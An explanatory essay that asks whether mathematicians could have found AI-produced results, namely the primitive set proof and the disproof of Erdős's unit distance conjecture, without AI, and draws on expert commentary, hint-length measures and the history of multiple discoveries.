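# Testing whether experts could have reached an AI's idea without the AI

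## What does it mean for an idea to be out of human reach?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce ideas that experts later adopt. Professional Go players use opening moves they first saw from computer programs, and mathematicians, programmers and laboratory scientists have built on proofs, algorithms and hypotheses from AI systems. An *adopted idea* is one that an AI system put forward first and that experts in the field now use or accept. Adopted ideas raise a question about a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the AI had not produced the idea. Would people have reached it anyway, and if so, when? Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, and the question must be stated more exactly than it usually is before any evidence can help answer it.

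### An example from number theory

In 1966 the mathematicians Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made a conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, where no member divides another. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members n. The conjecture was that the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a bound of about 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model reportedly produced a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős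 math problem*. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Price and the mathematicians Lichtman and Terence Tao, then used the method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* to settle several other open conjectures and to shorten the proof of a theorem from Lichtman's doctoral thesis.

The idea itself is short. A path starts at a number, divides it by one of its factors, and repeats this with each result until it reaches 1. Every number on the path divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. Suppose that a random path passes through each n with probability at least 1/(n log n). The score of a primitive set is then at most the sum of the probabilities that the path hits its members, and that sum cannot exceed 1. The bound depends on the rule for choosing the next divisor. Tao explains in his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt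 chains* (What's new, 2026) that earlier work had implicitly used the rule "divide by the largest prime factor", which in its simplest form gives a bound of about 1.78 instead of 1. The AI proof in effect divides n by q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. From 12, the old rule always goes to 4, while the new one goes to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each. The probabilities add up to 1 for every n because of a standard identity, which is equivalent to each number having only one factorisation into primes.

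A Scientific American headline described the AI's approach as "a method no human had thought of". Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself and got stuck, called the result a "Book Proof", Physics World reported, after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. These descriptions could easily lead readers to conclude that no human would have found the proof. Tao's comments to Scientific American suggest instead that people had looked in the wrong place. He said those who had worked on the problem had collectively made a "slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was "maybe easier than expected". According to Nature, the wrong turn was to begin by rephrasing the question in the language of probability, while the model kept the original wording. The formula at the heart of the proof was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics.

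### Three grades, and five things that fix a claim

The phrase "out of reach" covers claims of very different strength, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

- An idea is *out of reach in principle* if no human experts could find it, whatever their time, numbers and tools.
- An idea is *out of reach in practice* if experts who were trying, with the knowledge and tools of the day, would not have found it within a stated time.
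- Experts have *overlooked* an idea if they had the means to find it but none of them looked in the right place.

Experts can be capable of reaching an idea that they never would reach. A chemist who never tests a certain compound will not learn that it kills bacteria, although she could learn it in an afternoon. So proof that experts would have found an idea also proves that they could have, but showing that they would not have found it doesn't show that they couldn't. Specialists went sixty years without proving the 1966 conjecture, so it is fairly likely that they would not have proved it in the sixty-first. That record is almost no evidence about whether they could have.

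Even the modest claim that experts would not have found an idea depends on which experts are meant. Few mathematicians specialize in primitive sets, and most of those who used the key formula every day had no reason to read about primitive sets. The claim could therefore be true of the specialists but false of the profession as a whole.

Whether an idea is within reach also depends on what the experts already know. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) imagines a gifted child from ancient Rome who grows up in the present. He argues that she would manage whatever her modern neighbours manage, because Romans had about the same raw ability as we do but lacked our knowledge and conceptual tools. Much that was out of reach in practice for Roman engineers is now routine schoolwork for people with the same kind of brain.

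Whether an idea was out of human reach also depends on which tools the experts would still have had. "Without the AI" might mean without GPT-5.4 Pro, without any language model, or without computers. Alexeev and colleagues had help from an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro with one of their later theorems, and if only GPT-5.4 Pro had been missing, another model would probably have produced the idea soon afterwards. The claim also needs a time period. Saying that experts "would not have found" an idea, with no period given, means that they would never have found it, which is a far larger claim than most people intend.

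Finally, experts may not reach an idea if they have no reason to look for it, since people put their effort where they expect a return. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances in 2026. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America, suggests that the crucial factors were a willingness to suppose Erdős wrong and a great deal of work with known approaches.

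The 1966 conjecture shows that changing this item alone can change the verdict. Suppose the experts are number theorists who study primitive sets, and they have the literature as it stood at the start of 2026, computers but no language models, and one year. If, like their predecessors, they have no reason to doubt the usual first move, they would very probably fail, since people with nearly the same resources had failed before them. The idea then counts as out of reach in practice for that year. If somebody gives them a reason to suspect the first move, with everything else unchanged, the verdict becomes "overlooked". Such a reason existed in print. Lichtman had shown that the analogous statement for a related class of sets, one to which the largest-prime-factor rule is well suited, fails by exactly the factor that the rule loses. Alexeev and colleagues remark that in retrospect this helps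 to explain why abandoning the rule works. A specialist who took the failure as a warning and tried the other natural ways of dividing a number down might well have found the von Mangoldt weights within the year. The identity behind them is textbook material, and the proof takes less than a page.

No one can claim more than "might well". People who know an answer tend to overestimate how easily others would have found it, and giving experts a reason to distrust the first move already reveals part of the idea. The boundary between the two lower grades is also unclear. Experts had looked at the problem for decades, but not at this approach. Someone who counts any work on the problem as "looking" will put the idea out of reach in practice, while someone who counts only work on this approach will agree with Alexeev and colleagues, who write that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since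 a 1935 paper by Erdős.

Why experts had not reached an idea affects how we should value an AI's contribution. If an AI system mostly finds ideas that experts have overlooked, it is useful because it tries things people neglected, and a field could get some of the same benefit with fewer resources by swapping methods with neighbouring fields or by returning to old problems without using the usual first step. If an idea was out of reach in practice, the natural measure of the AI's contribution is the number of years it saved. If ideas are out of reach in principle, people would always depend on machines for them and might be unable to judge them. The distinction also affects how we judge the system, because solving a famous open problem is poor evidence of ability if the problem turns out to have been easy. Experts already warn, as Scientific American noted, that Erdős's problems are an imperfect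 benchmark because they vary so widely in difficulty and significance.

### What each grade implies about the AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system could greatly outperform people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. It suits work that divides into parts, such as building a space shuttle. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by roughly the margin that separates people from chimpanzees or dolphins.

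Bostrom also separates direct from indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do now, and its indirect reach includes what it could do after building something better. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Humans today also have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Direct reach is harder to compare. Bostrom thinks a faster mind has the advantage on long sequences of steps that must be done in order, and a larger group of minds on tasks that can be divided up. He ranks quality highest, though only "in some vague sense", because there may be problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve without first enhancing themselves.

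People built GPT-5.4 Pro, so anything it finds is already within humanity's indirect reach. The question of whether experts could have found an idea without the AI is therefore about their direct reach.

Finding an overlooked idea implies hardly any mental advantage, because the AI only had to look where people had not, and a stubborn person of ordinary talent might have done the same. Finding an idea that was out of reach in practice does imply an advantage, but it could be of any kind. A system might save experts ten years by thinking faster, by running as a thousand copies, or by thinking better. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, blurs the line between speed and numbers by arguing that a single system can do whatever a comparably fast collective can, at least as well. This includes the variety of approach that seems special to a group,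 since one fast system can try different approaches at different times. The work on the 1966 conjecture had lacked that variety.

It is also unclear how much adding more human experts helps. A commenter on the same notes reported that, by his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed science's limited capacity to notice and spread good work, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The count comes from a forum discussion and deserves little weight, but the disagreement affects any estimate of what more experts would have achieved. If the commenter is right, the extra experts would add almost nothing.

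Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as superior to humans in practice, by so wide a margin that calling it qualitatively superior is the least misleading description. He does not claim that its ideas would be out of human reach in principle. In 1998 he pointed out that a superintelligence would surely be computable, so people could simulate it step by step and do everything it does, "given enough time and resources". In a comment listed under *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a participant in the reading group argued that if people can already carry out any computation slowly, it is hard to say how quality differs from speed.

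The simulation argument is correct, but it is too permissive a test of whether experts could have found an idea. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. A person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about thirty million years to reproduce one second of its work, and might understand none of it at the end. For mathematical proofs there is an even cruder method. Someone with unlimited time could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length, check each one, and eventually reach any proof that exists. Nobody would say that experts had found an idea by either procedure. For "out of reach in principle" to mean anything, finding an idea has to mean arriving at it by thought that the finder can follow.

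### Are some ideas closed to human minds?

People have long disputed whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that none are. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand and create any explanation that anything can understand. He reasons that a human brain with enough time and external memory can run any program that any computer can run, so other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and technology can supply both. He thinks that claiming there is a further gap, which no such aid could close, amounts to claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, and he sees no more reason to believe that than to believe in magic.

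Noam Chomsky, a linguist, and Colin McGinn, a philosopher, take the opposite side. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to make progress on, and mysteries, which they are not. He argued from his work in linguistics that children learn a language quickly from little evidence because their minds come with a rich structure, and that a structure that makes some kinds of knowledge easy to acquire will make others impossible. He expects the ability to form scientific theories to work in the same way. McGinn made the position more precise in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A property closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and one closed to us may be open to some other creature.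 His main candidate for a property closed to humans is the one that links the brain to consciousness. He argues that we know consciousness by introspection and brains by perception, and that neither faculty gives us the property that connects them.

The main question is whether people differ from other animals only by degree or have crossed a threshold, like the one between a fixed-purpose calculator and a programmable computer. If the difference is one of degree, it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first species with no ideas beyond its reach. If there is a threshold, the limits of rats do not show that humans have limits too. Deutsch's argument is weak where it moves from computing to explaining, because a person whose brain could run any program might not understand the program it was running. The opposing argument, that some ideas are beyond us, lacks a confirmed example.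 People cannot tell whether an unsolved question is beyond them or only very hard, and no AI has produced an answer that experts accept to any of the questions McGinn proposes as candidates, which include consciousness and free will.

No finite test could show that an idea is out of human reach in principle. That claim covers all experts, with any amount of time and any tools, while a test can only sample some of them for a limited time. Even if a thousand mathematicians fail for a century, another may succeed the year after, and a single success would refute the claim. Establishing it would require a well-confirmed theory of the limits of human thought, and no such theory exists.

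If experts have understood an idea well enough to use it, teach it and build on it, then their ways of forming concepts do extend to it, and it is not closed to them in McGinn's sense. Such understanding is evidence against the strongest grade, but only weak evidence, because a mind might be able to follow every line of an argument and still have no way of coming up with it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this with a pencil in an hour or so, but Cole is said to have spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors. Experts can even adopt an idea without understanding it, as when a player copies a computer's move because it wins, without knowing why it works.

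The 1966 conjecture shows that the two abilities can also be separated in the other direction. On his blog What's new, Tao divides mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means relating it to what came before and what might follow. He writes that AI tools made generation and verification extremely fast, while digestion remained slow and needed expert attention. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. The language of random paths, in which the idea now seems so natural, came largely from the people who did this work.

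### Whose idea was it?

These grades apply to an AI's idea only if the idea came from the AI and not from its operator, prompt or training text. Price's case is unusually clear on the first two counts, because he did not know the history of the problem and used one prompt, so he had no hint to give. Alexeev and colleagues also mention several proofs that a group called Arb Research generated with GPT-5.4. If those runs did not start from the published proof, they make it less likely that the result depended on Price's wording. The origins of other theorems in the same paper are more mixed. For the short proof of the theorem from Lichtman's thesis, the human authors contributed the downward path of divisors and suggested two of the key lemmas, and GPT-5.4 Pro assisted. Crediting the model with the whole paper would mean testing whether experts could have reached ideas that experts in fact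 supplied.

It is harder to rule out training text as the source of an idea. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only located existing solutions, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*. Those ideas were within human reach because people had already published them. Most cases fall somewhere between that one and a wholly new thought. The von Mangoldt identity surely appeared many times in GPT-5.4 Pro's training data, and every analytic number theorist learns it while studying for a degree. The model's own contribution would be applying the identity to primitive sets, and that step has to be missing from the literature, not just unfamiliar to the specialists who were asked.

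## Could mathematicians have disproved the unit distance conjecture without AI?

Few mathematicians work on primitive sets, so it is not very surprising that they missed a short proof. That explanation is less convincing for the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. It was perhaps the best-known open problem about finite sets of points, and people had worked on it for eighty years when OpenAI announced a counterexample from one of its internal models on 20 May 2026. The disproof is also the best-documented case of its kind, because OpenAI released it with a companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper shortens the argument, traces its sources and includes comments from each mathematician on what it means. Several of them say why people had missed it.

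### The problem and Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that certain slanted steps, rather than the steps between neighbours, have length 1. In a grid with unit spacing, moving 1 across and 2 up covers a distance of √5, and so do the seven other steps that come from swapping the two numbers or changing their signs. Dividing every coordinate by √5 gives all eight steps length 1. In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) counts 1,848 unit distances in a 23 by 23 grid scaled this way, compared with 1,012 for unit spacing.

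Longer steps give even more unit distances. Sixteen steps have length √65, including (8, 1) and (7, 4), and thirty-two have length √1105. These numbers are products of primes that are one more than a multiple of 4 (65 is 5 × 13, and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17), and each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps. But the grid must be large enough to hold the steps. Adding a prime p multiplies the number of points needed by about p, and because the primes keep growing, the tenth doubling multiplies it by about 89. The number of unit distances therefore grows only a little faster than n, like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, though extremely slowly.

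In its usual form, Erdős's conjecture is that for any fixed ε above zero, n points in the plane determine fewer than n^(1 + ε) unit distances once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound is a constant times n^(4/3), which Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter obtained in 1984. The OpenAI model's construction gives at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances for one fixed positive ε and arbitrarily large n, so the conjecture is false.

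### How the counterexample works

The construction starts by treating each grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, with a and b whole, are called the *Gaussian integers*. Some ordinary primes can be factored in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number at distance √65 from zero, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each prime that splits this way doubles the number of steps because it offers a choice of two factors.

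The Gaussian integers are the whole numbers of one *number field*. A number field's degree is the number of rational coordinates needed to describe each of its members. The numbers a + bi, with a and b rational, form a field of degree 2, and adding √2 gives a field of degree 4. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair. This gives f two-way choices, so the number of combinations doubles each time f increases by one, without a larger prime.

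The whole numbers of such a field have 2f coordinates, but the plane has only two. These numbers form a regular lattice in a space made up of f separate planes. The construction takes a box-shaped piece of this lattice and keeps only each point's position in one of the planes. In general, a step of length 1 in that plane could be very long in the others and move a point out of the box. The proof avoids this by using CM fields, in which a number that has length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them. Many points therefore stay inside the box after such a step.

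Suppose that, after all losses, each increase of f by one multiplies the number of points by A and the number of unit steps per point by B. Then there are n = A^f points, each with about B^f partners at unit distance, and the number of pairs is about n^(1 + log B/log A). If, for illustration, A = 1,000 and B = 2, the extra exponent is about 0.1 however large n becomes. In Erdős's grid, each doubling of the number of partners per point requires multiplying the number of points by a larger factor than the previous doubling did, whereas here the factor stays the same.

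The proof needs B to be larger than 1, and it must also overcome two losses. The first arises because the factors in larger fields are often *ideals*, sets of numbers that stand in for a factor when no single number will do. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and two ideals in the same class differ by a factor that is an actual number. The proof sorts all the choices into classes and uses the largest class, which holds at least the average number of choices. Ratios within that class supply the steps of length 1, so the sorting divides the number of steps by at most the number of classes. The second loss arises because the whole numbers of the field may lie far apart, which reduces the number of points in the box. The discriminant measures this spread and also limits the number of classes. The construction works if the discriminant grows no faster than a constant raised to the power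 of the degree.

Fields like that come from *class field towers*. A tower is a chain of fields, each containing the one below, where a fixed list of primes accounts for the whole discriminant. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that some towers never end. By their test, if d generators and r relations describe the group of symmetries of the whole tower, and r is at most d²/4, then the group is infinite and the tower never ends. Requiring a chosen prime to split completely at every level adds one relation. Alon and colleagues give an example where the list of primes is 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the prime that must split is 101. The group has five generators and at most six relations, so it narrowly passes the test, since 25/4 is 6.25.

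### What was already in print

Mathematicians had used nearly all of these ingredients for other purposes. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument to bound part of the class group, following an idea of Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They needed only one number from it, while the unit distance proof needs a great many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built infinite towers where infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof requires. Hendrik Lenstra had used towers to make error-correcting codes, and others had used them to make sphere packings.

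The new step was to let the degree of the number field grow without limit in a problem about the plane. High-dimensional lattices are natural to try for codes and sphere packings, which involve spaces of many dimensions, but nothing in a question about points in a plane suggests them. Arul Shankar, a number theorist and co-author of the companion paper, distinguishes two changes to Erdős's method: fixing the primes and varying the field, which is familiar in some parts of number theory, and using a tower instead of a family of fields of the same degree, which is much less common.

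The model's write-up did not properly cite this earlier work, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects to that. If a human author had left out the references, she says, readers would assume that the author had come up with the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model that is "in some sense" familiar with the whole literature. It is still an open question whether anyone would have put the published components together for this problem.

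### Why people had missed it

Noga Alon of Princeton University believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, as had many outside the field. He concludes that the AI did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Many failed attempts to disprove the conjecture would be good evidence that mathematicians could not, in practice, have found the counterexample without AI. But Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort went into proving the conjecture, and failed attempts to prove it are weak evidence of how hard it was to disprove.

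Mathematicians had reasons to believe the conjecture. Erdős repeatedly said that he believed it. In 2025 Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had shown that for most ways of measuring length in the plane the number of unit distances cannot much exceed n log n, and Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives this result as part of the reason the conjecture was generally believed. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge and the Collège de France had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He expected the conjecture to be proved in time because of a related question, how few different distances n points can determine. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely settled that question, and the unit distance conjecture would have implied its answer.

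Bloom explains the eighty years as the absence of a coincidence. A good mathematician would have had to

1. spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture,
2. try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had said so often that it was true,
3. believe that extending the original grid to other number fields was worth a lot of time, and
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems answer the question that this leads to.

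Bloom thinks the AI met all four conditions. The news surprised him, but less so when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, extension of Erdős's grid.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. As the number theorist Will Sawin explains in the companion paper, the obvious way to extend the grid is to choose one larger field and take bigger and bigger pieces of it. This only gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses, because prime factors thin out with size in the same way in every number field. Someone who tried a field of degree 4 and then one of degree 6 would see no improvement and would have no reason to try degree 100. The bound improves only if the degree grows while the size of the box stays fixed.

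Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had come close. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, but made no progress. He also thought of the decisive step, letting the degree increase, but did not pursue it. He calls increasing the degree "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires many decisions at once, such as how large the primes and the box should be and how much splitting to insist on, and it is hard to keep any intuition for what is happening. He warns that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact". Tsimerman, one of the strongest number theorists alive, received the Fields Medal two months after the announcement and said the same day that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the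 Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). His attempt was too short to show that a determined one would have failed, but it is still the best evidence against calling the step easy.

The model's output records similar doubts. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an edited summary of the model's working, describes several constructions that fail, including ones based on hypercubes, roots of unity and powers of (3 + 4i)/5. It remarks that with larger number fields "the bookkeeping may kill the gain", but the model carried on. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* argues that even the few people who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to follow such a tedious path with no sign of success.

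### Would a team of experts have found it?

Wood believes that if somebody had assembled the same level and type of expertise a month earlier to find a counterexample, and those people had worked for about as long as they spent on the AI's solution, they would have found one. She adds that without the AI's claim, nobody had a particular reason to look for one, gather such a group or persuade its members to take part.

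Wood's imagined team has more help than it first appears. The instruction to find a counterexample removes Bloom's second condition. Choosing the members removes the fourth and makes the third much easier, because a team with many number theorists would naturally try number fields. Before May 2026 nobody knew that the problem needed these people. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says that researchers at OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he had little experience with the problem itself. Shankar and Wood had never come across the problem. A geometer organising a search in April would probably not have thought to invite them. Wood had also read the proof before she made her estimate, as had all the contributors to the companion paper, which OpenAI solicited. Her estimate is plausible for experts who already know which answer to look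 for and which field to look in, but Tsimerman's experience is a reason to doubt that even they would have been quick.

Mathematicians had some incentive to look for a counterexample, since Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. They have also found ideas of this sort before. Litt compares the proof with Zeev Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, where a short, clever argument settled a well-known problem. He thinks such cases have been rare, but suspects many more will soon turn up. He suggests they arise because people become attached to a wrong approach or belief, or because the solution needs ideas from an area few of them know. Both causes seem to apply to the unit distance conjecture.

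### How long a hint would experts have needed?

Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by its *hint length*, the length of the shortest sequence of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct it. To count the bits, he imagines a book of standard hints in which the most frequently useful ones have the shortest codes. The measure adapts Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. The idea came up in discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri, and Gowers calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts".

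Gowers raises several objections to this himself. An expert can always do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints, so a very short hint saves little work. He therefore suggests measuring the total work as something like 2^k + t, where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof with the hint in hand. A 3-bit hint adds 8 to the total and a 30-bit hint adds about a billion. Longer hints leave less to reconstruct, so t falls as k rises.

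Even this measure leaves out the time spent on hints that lead nowhere. If an expert needed a week to see that a hint was useless, trying all 1,024 of the 10-bit hints could take about twenty years. A hint can also be short but very surprising. Some simple proofs take a long time to find because they use ideas that have "no right to work" or that come from a distant area of mathematics. Gowers thinks the measure could be adjusted to handle both problems, though he doesn't work out how.

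For the unit distance proof he suggests roughly these hints:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Use a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the prime ideals small.

Advice to look for a counterexample rather than a proof takes only one bit to state. Gowers argues that it conveys more than one bit of information, because he and most others thought the conjecture was very probably true. In information theory, learning something to which one had given probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, so the advice conveys 4.3 bits to a mathematician who saw a 5% chance that the conjecture was false.

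Generalising the best known construction is very common advice, and Gowers thinks following it would take a mathematician a long way. Anyone who sees Erdős's grid as the Gaussian integers will naturally ask about other number fields. Sawin suggested the hint about increasing degree. He thought it would allow substantial further progress but would probably not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Tsimerman had already thought of part of it and given up on it. A hint from somebody who knows the proof therefore gives a mathematician both the idea and the assurance that it works, but the measure counts only the idea.

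Gowers has the impression that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, even allowing for surprise, because experts would know much of the rest or could look it up. He guesses that an expert would need quite a bit more help to reach Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances, which combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If so, the AI's result is a lesser feat than theirs, at least by this measure. But Gowers says that he is "speculating wildly" and lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the AI's proof in detail, and he doesn't report testing the hints on experts who had not seen it. Even if experts needed only a short hint, they might not have found the idea soon, because that also depends on how likely they were to think of the hint themselves.

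### Bloom's conditions as a calculation

Bloom's conditions allow a rough estimate of that chance. The figures here are invented only to show how the conditions combine. Suppose that 100 people have worked seriously on the problem, 5% of them tried to disprove the conjecture, 10% of those tried other number fields, and 10% of those knew the necessary theory.

| People who | Without a hint | After "look for a counterexample" |
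|---|---|---|
| work seriously on the problem | 100 | 100 |
| try to disprove it | 5 | 100 |
| also extend the grid to other fields | 0.5 | 10 |
| also know the class field theory | 0.05 | 1 |

Without a hint, the expected number of discoverers is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is about 5%. If all 100 people accept the one-sentence hint, the expected number rises twentyfold, to 1, and the chance of at least one discoverer rises to about 63%, even though nobody's ability has changed. In Gowers's terms, each person's 1 in 2,000 chance of meeting the last three conditions without the hint corresponds to about 11 bits, and the hint supplies 4.3 of them.

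The estimate counts everyone who meets the four conditions as a discoverer, but Tsimerman's attempt suggests that they would also need to persist without encouragement. If only one in five did, the chance of success after the hint would fall to about 18%. The estimate may also be too low, because people who know class field theory are much more likely to try other number fields, so the last two conditions tend to occur together. If half of those who tried other number fields knew the theory, the expected number of discoverers without a hint would be 0.25 instead of 0.05. Neither change affects the twentyfold gain from the hint, which depends only on the assumption that 5% of the workers were looking for a counterexample. If a fifth had been, the gain would have been fivefold.

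### What people did once they had the idea

Mathematicians quickly improved the result. The model's proof showed only that some positive ε exists. After reading it, Sawin saw that one splitting prime was enough, though the model had used many. The simplified proof in the companion paper gives an ε of about 6 × 10^−38. *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (Sawin, 2026) then raised this to 0.014. The upper bound allows an ε of at most 1/3, about 24 times larger.

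Much of that improvement required no new ideas. The simplified proof raises its prime to a power k that is barely above the minimum the argument needs, and doubling k in the same formula gives an ε of about 2 × 10^−20. The remaining eighteen orders of magnitude took more skill. Sawin used general ideals instead of only the field's whole numbers, replaced the number of classes with a smaller quantity, and relaxed the requirement that the chosen primes split completely.

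After that, outsiders could contribute. Emmerich, a computer scientist who says he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, treated the choice of Sawin's parameters as an optimisation problem. He reached 0.0152 with a search that ran for less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. By June, users of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, had reported values above 0.036. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says that any finite set of numbers must have many different sums or many different products. Bloom explained that construction in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026) on 31 May, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement.

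A second AI system disproved a version of the conjecture. Anthropic's *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* also uses class field towers and fields of growing degree but gets its unit steps differently. It refutes only Erdős's sharper claim that the exponent never exceeds 1 + C/log log n for some constant C. Its number of points grows faster than exponentially with the degree, so its extra exponent still shrinks to zero. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's staff gave the problem to isolated copies of its model Claude Mythos, which reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. If "without the AI" means only without OpenAI's model, another AI would probably have found the counterexample soon. The second route also makes it a little more likely that a person searching for a counterexample would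 have found one.

These follow-ups support Bloom and Wood's view that mathematicians had the knowledge and skill to handle the construction but lacked a reason to try it. But the few weeks that people took to improve the result are a poor guide to how long they would have needed to discover it, because extending an idea is easier than finding it. When Sawin sharpened each step, he knew that the exponent was already positive and that any improvement would count. Tsimerman had considered fields of growing degree without knowing whether any choice of parameters would give a gain, and months of careful work might have only reproduced Erdős's old bound.

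## How often do people make the same discovery independently?

Whether people would have found the unit distance counterexample without AI depends on how many people we should have expected to find it. Nobody can measure that number for a single idea, but there is some evidence for large sets of ideas. When two people make the same discovery independently, the world would still have had it if either of them had missed it. Sociologists call such a discovery a *multiple*, and a discovery made by only one person or team a *singleton*. If most discoveries are multiples, it seems reasonable to presume that somebody else would have had an AI's idea before long. Researchers have been counting multiples for a century, but their estimates of the rate range from 0.02% to more than 5%, partly because they have counted different things.

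### Lists of multiples

In 1922, the Columbia sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published an influential list of parallel discoveries. Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) recounts that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their article, gives the total as 148. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad became inevitable once people had railroads and electric motors.

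The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further in 1961, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton collected 264 multiples dating from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent a decade searching by hand and collected 1,434, dating from 1350 to 1990. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes this as the largest such collection.

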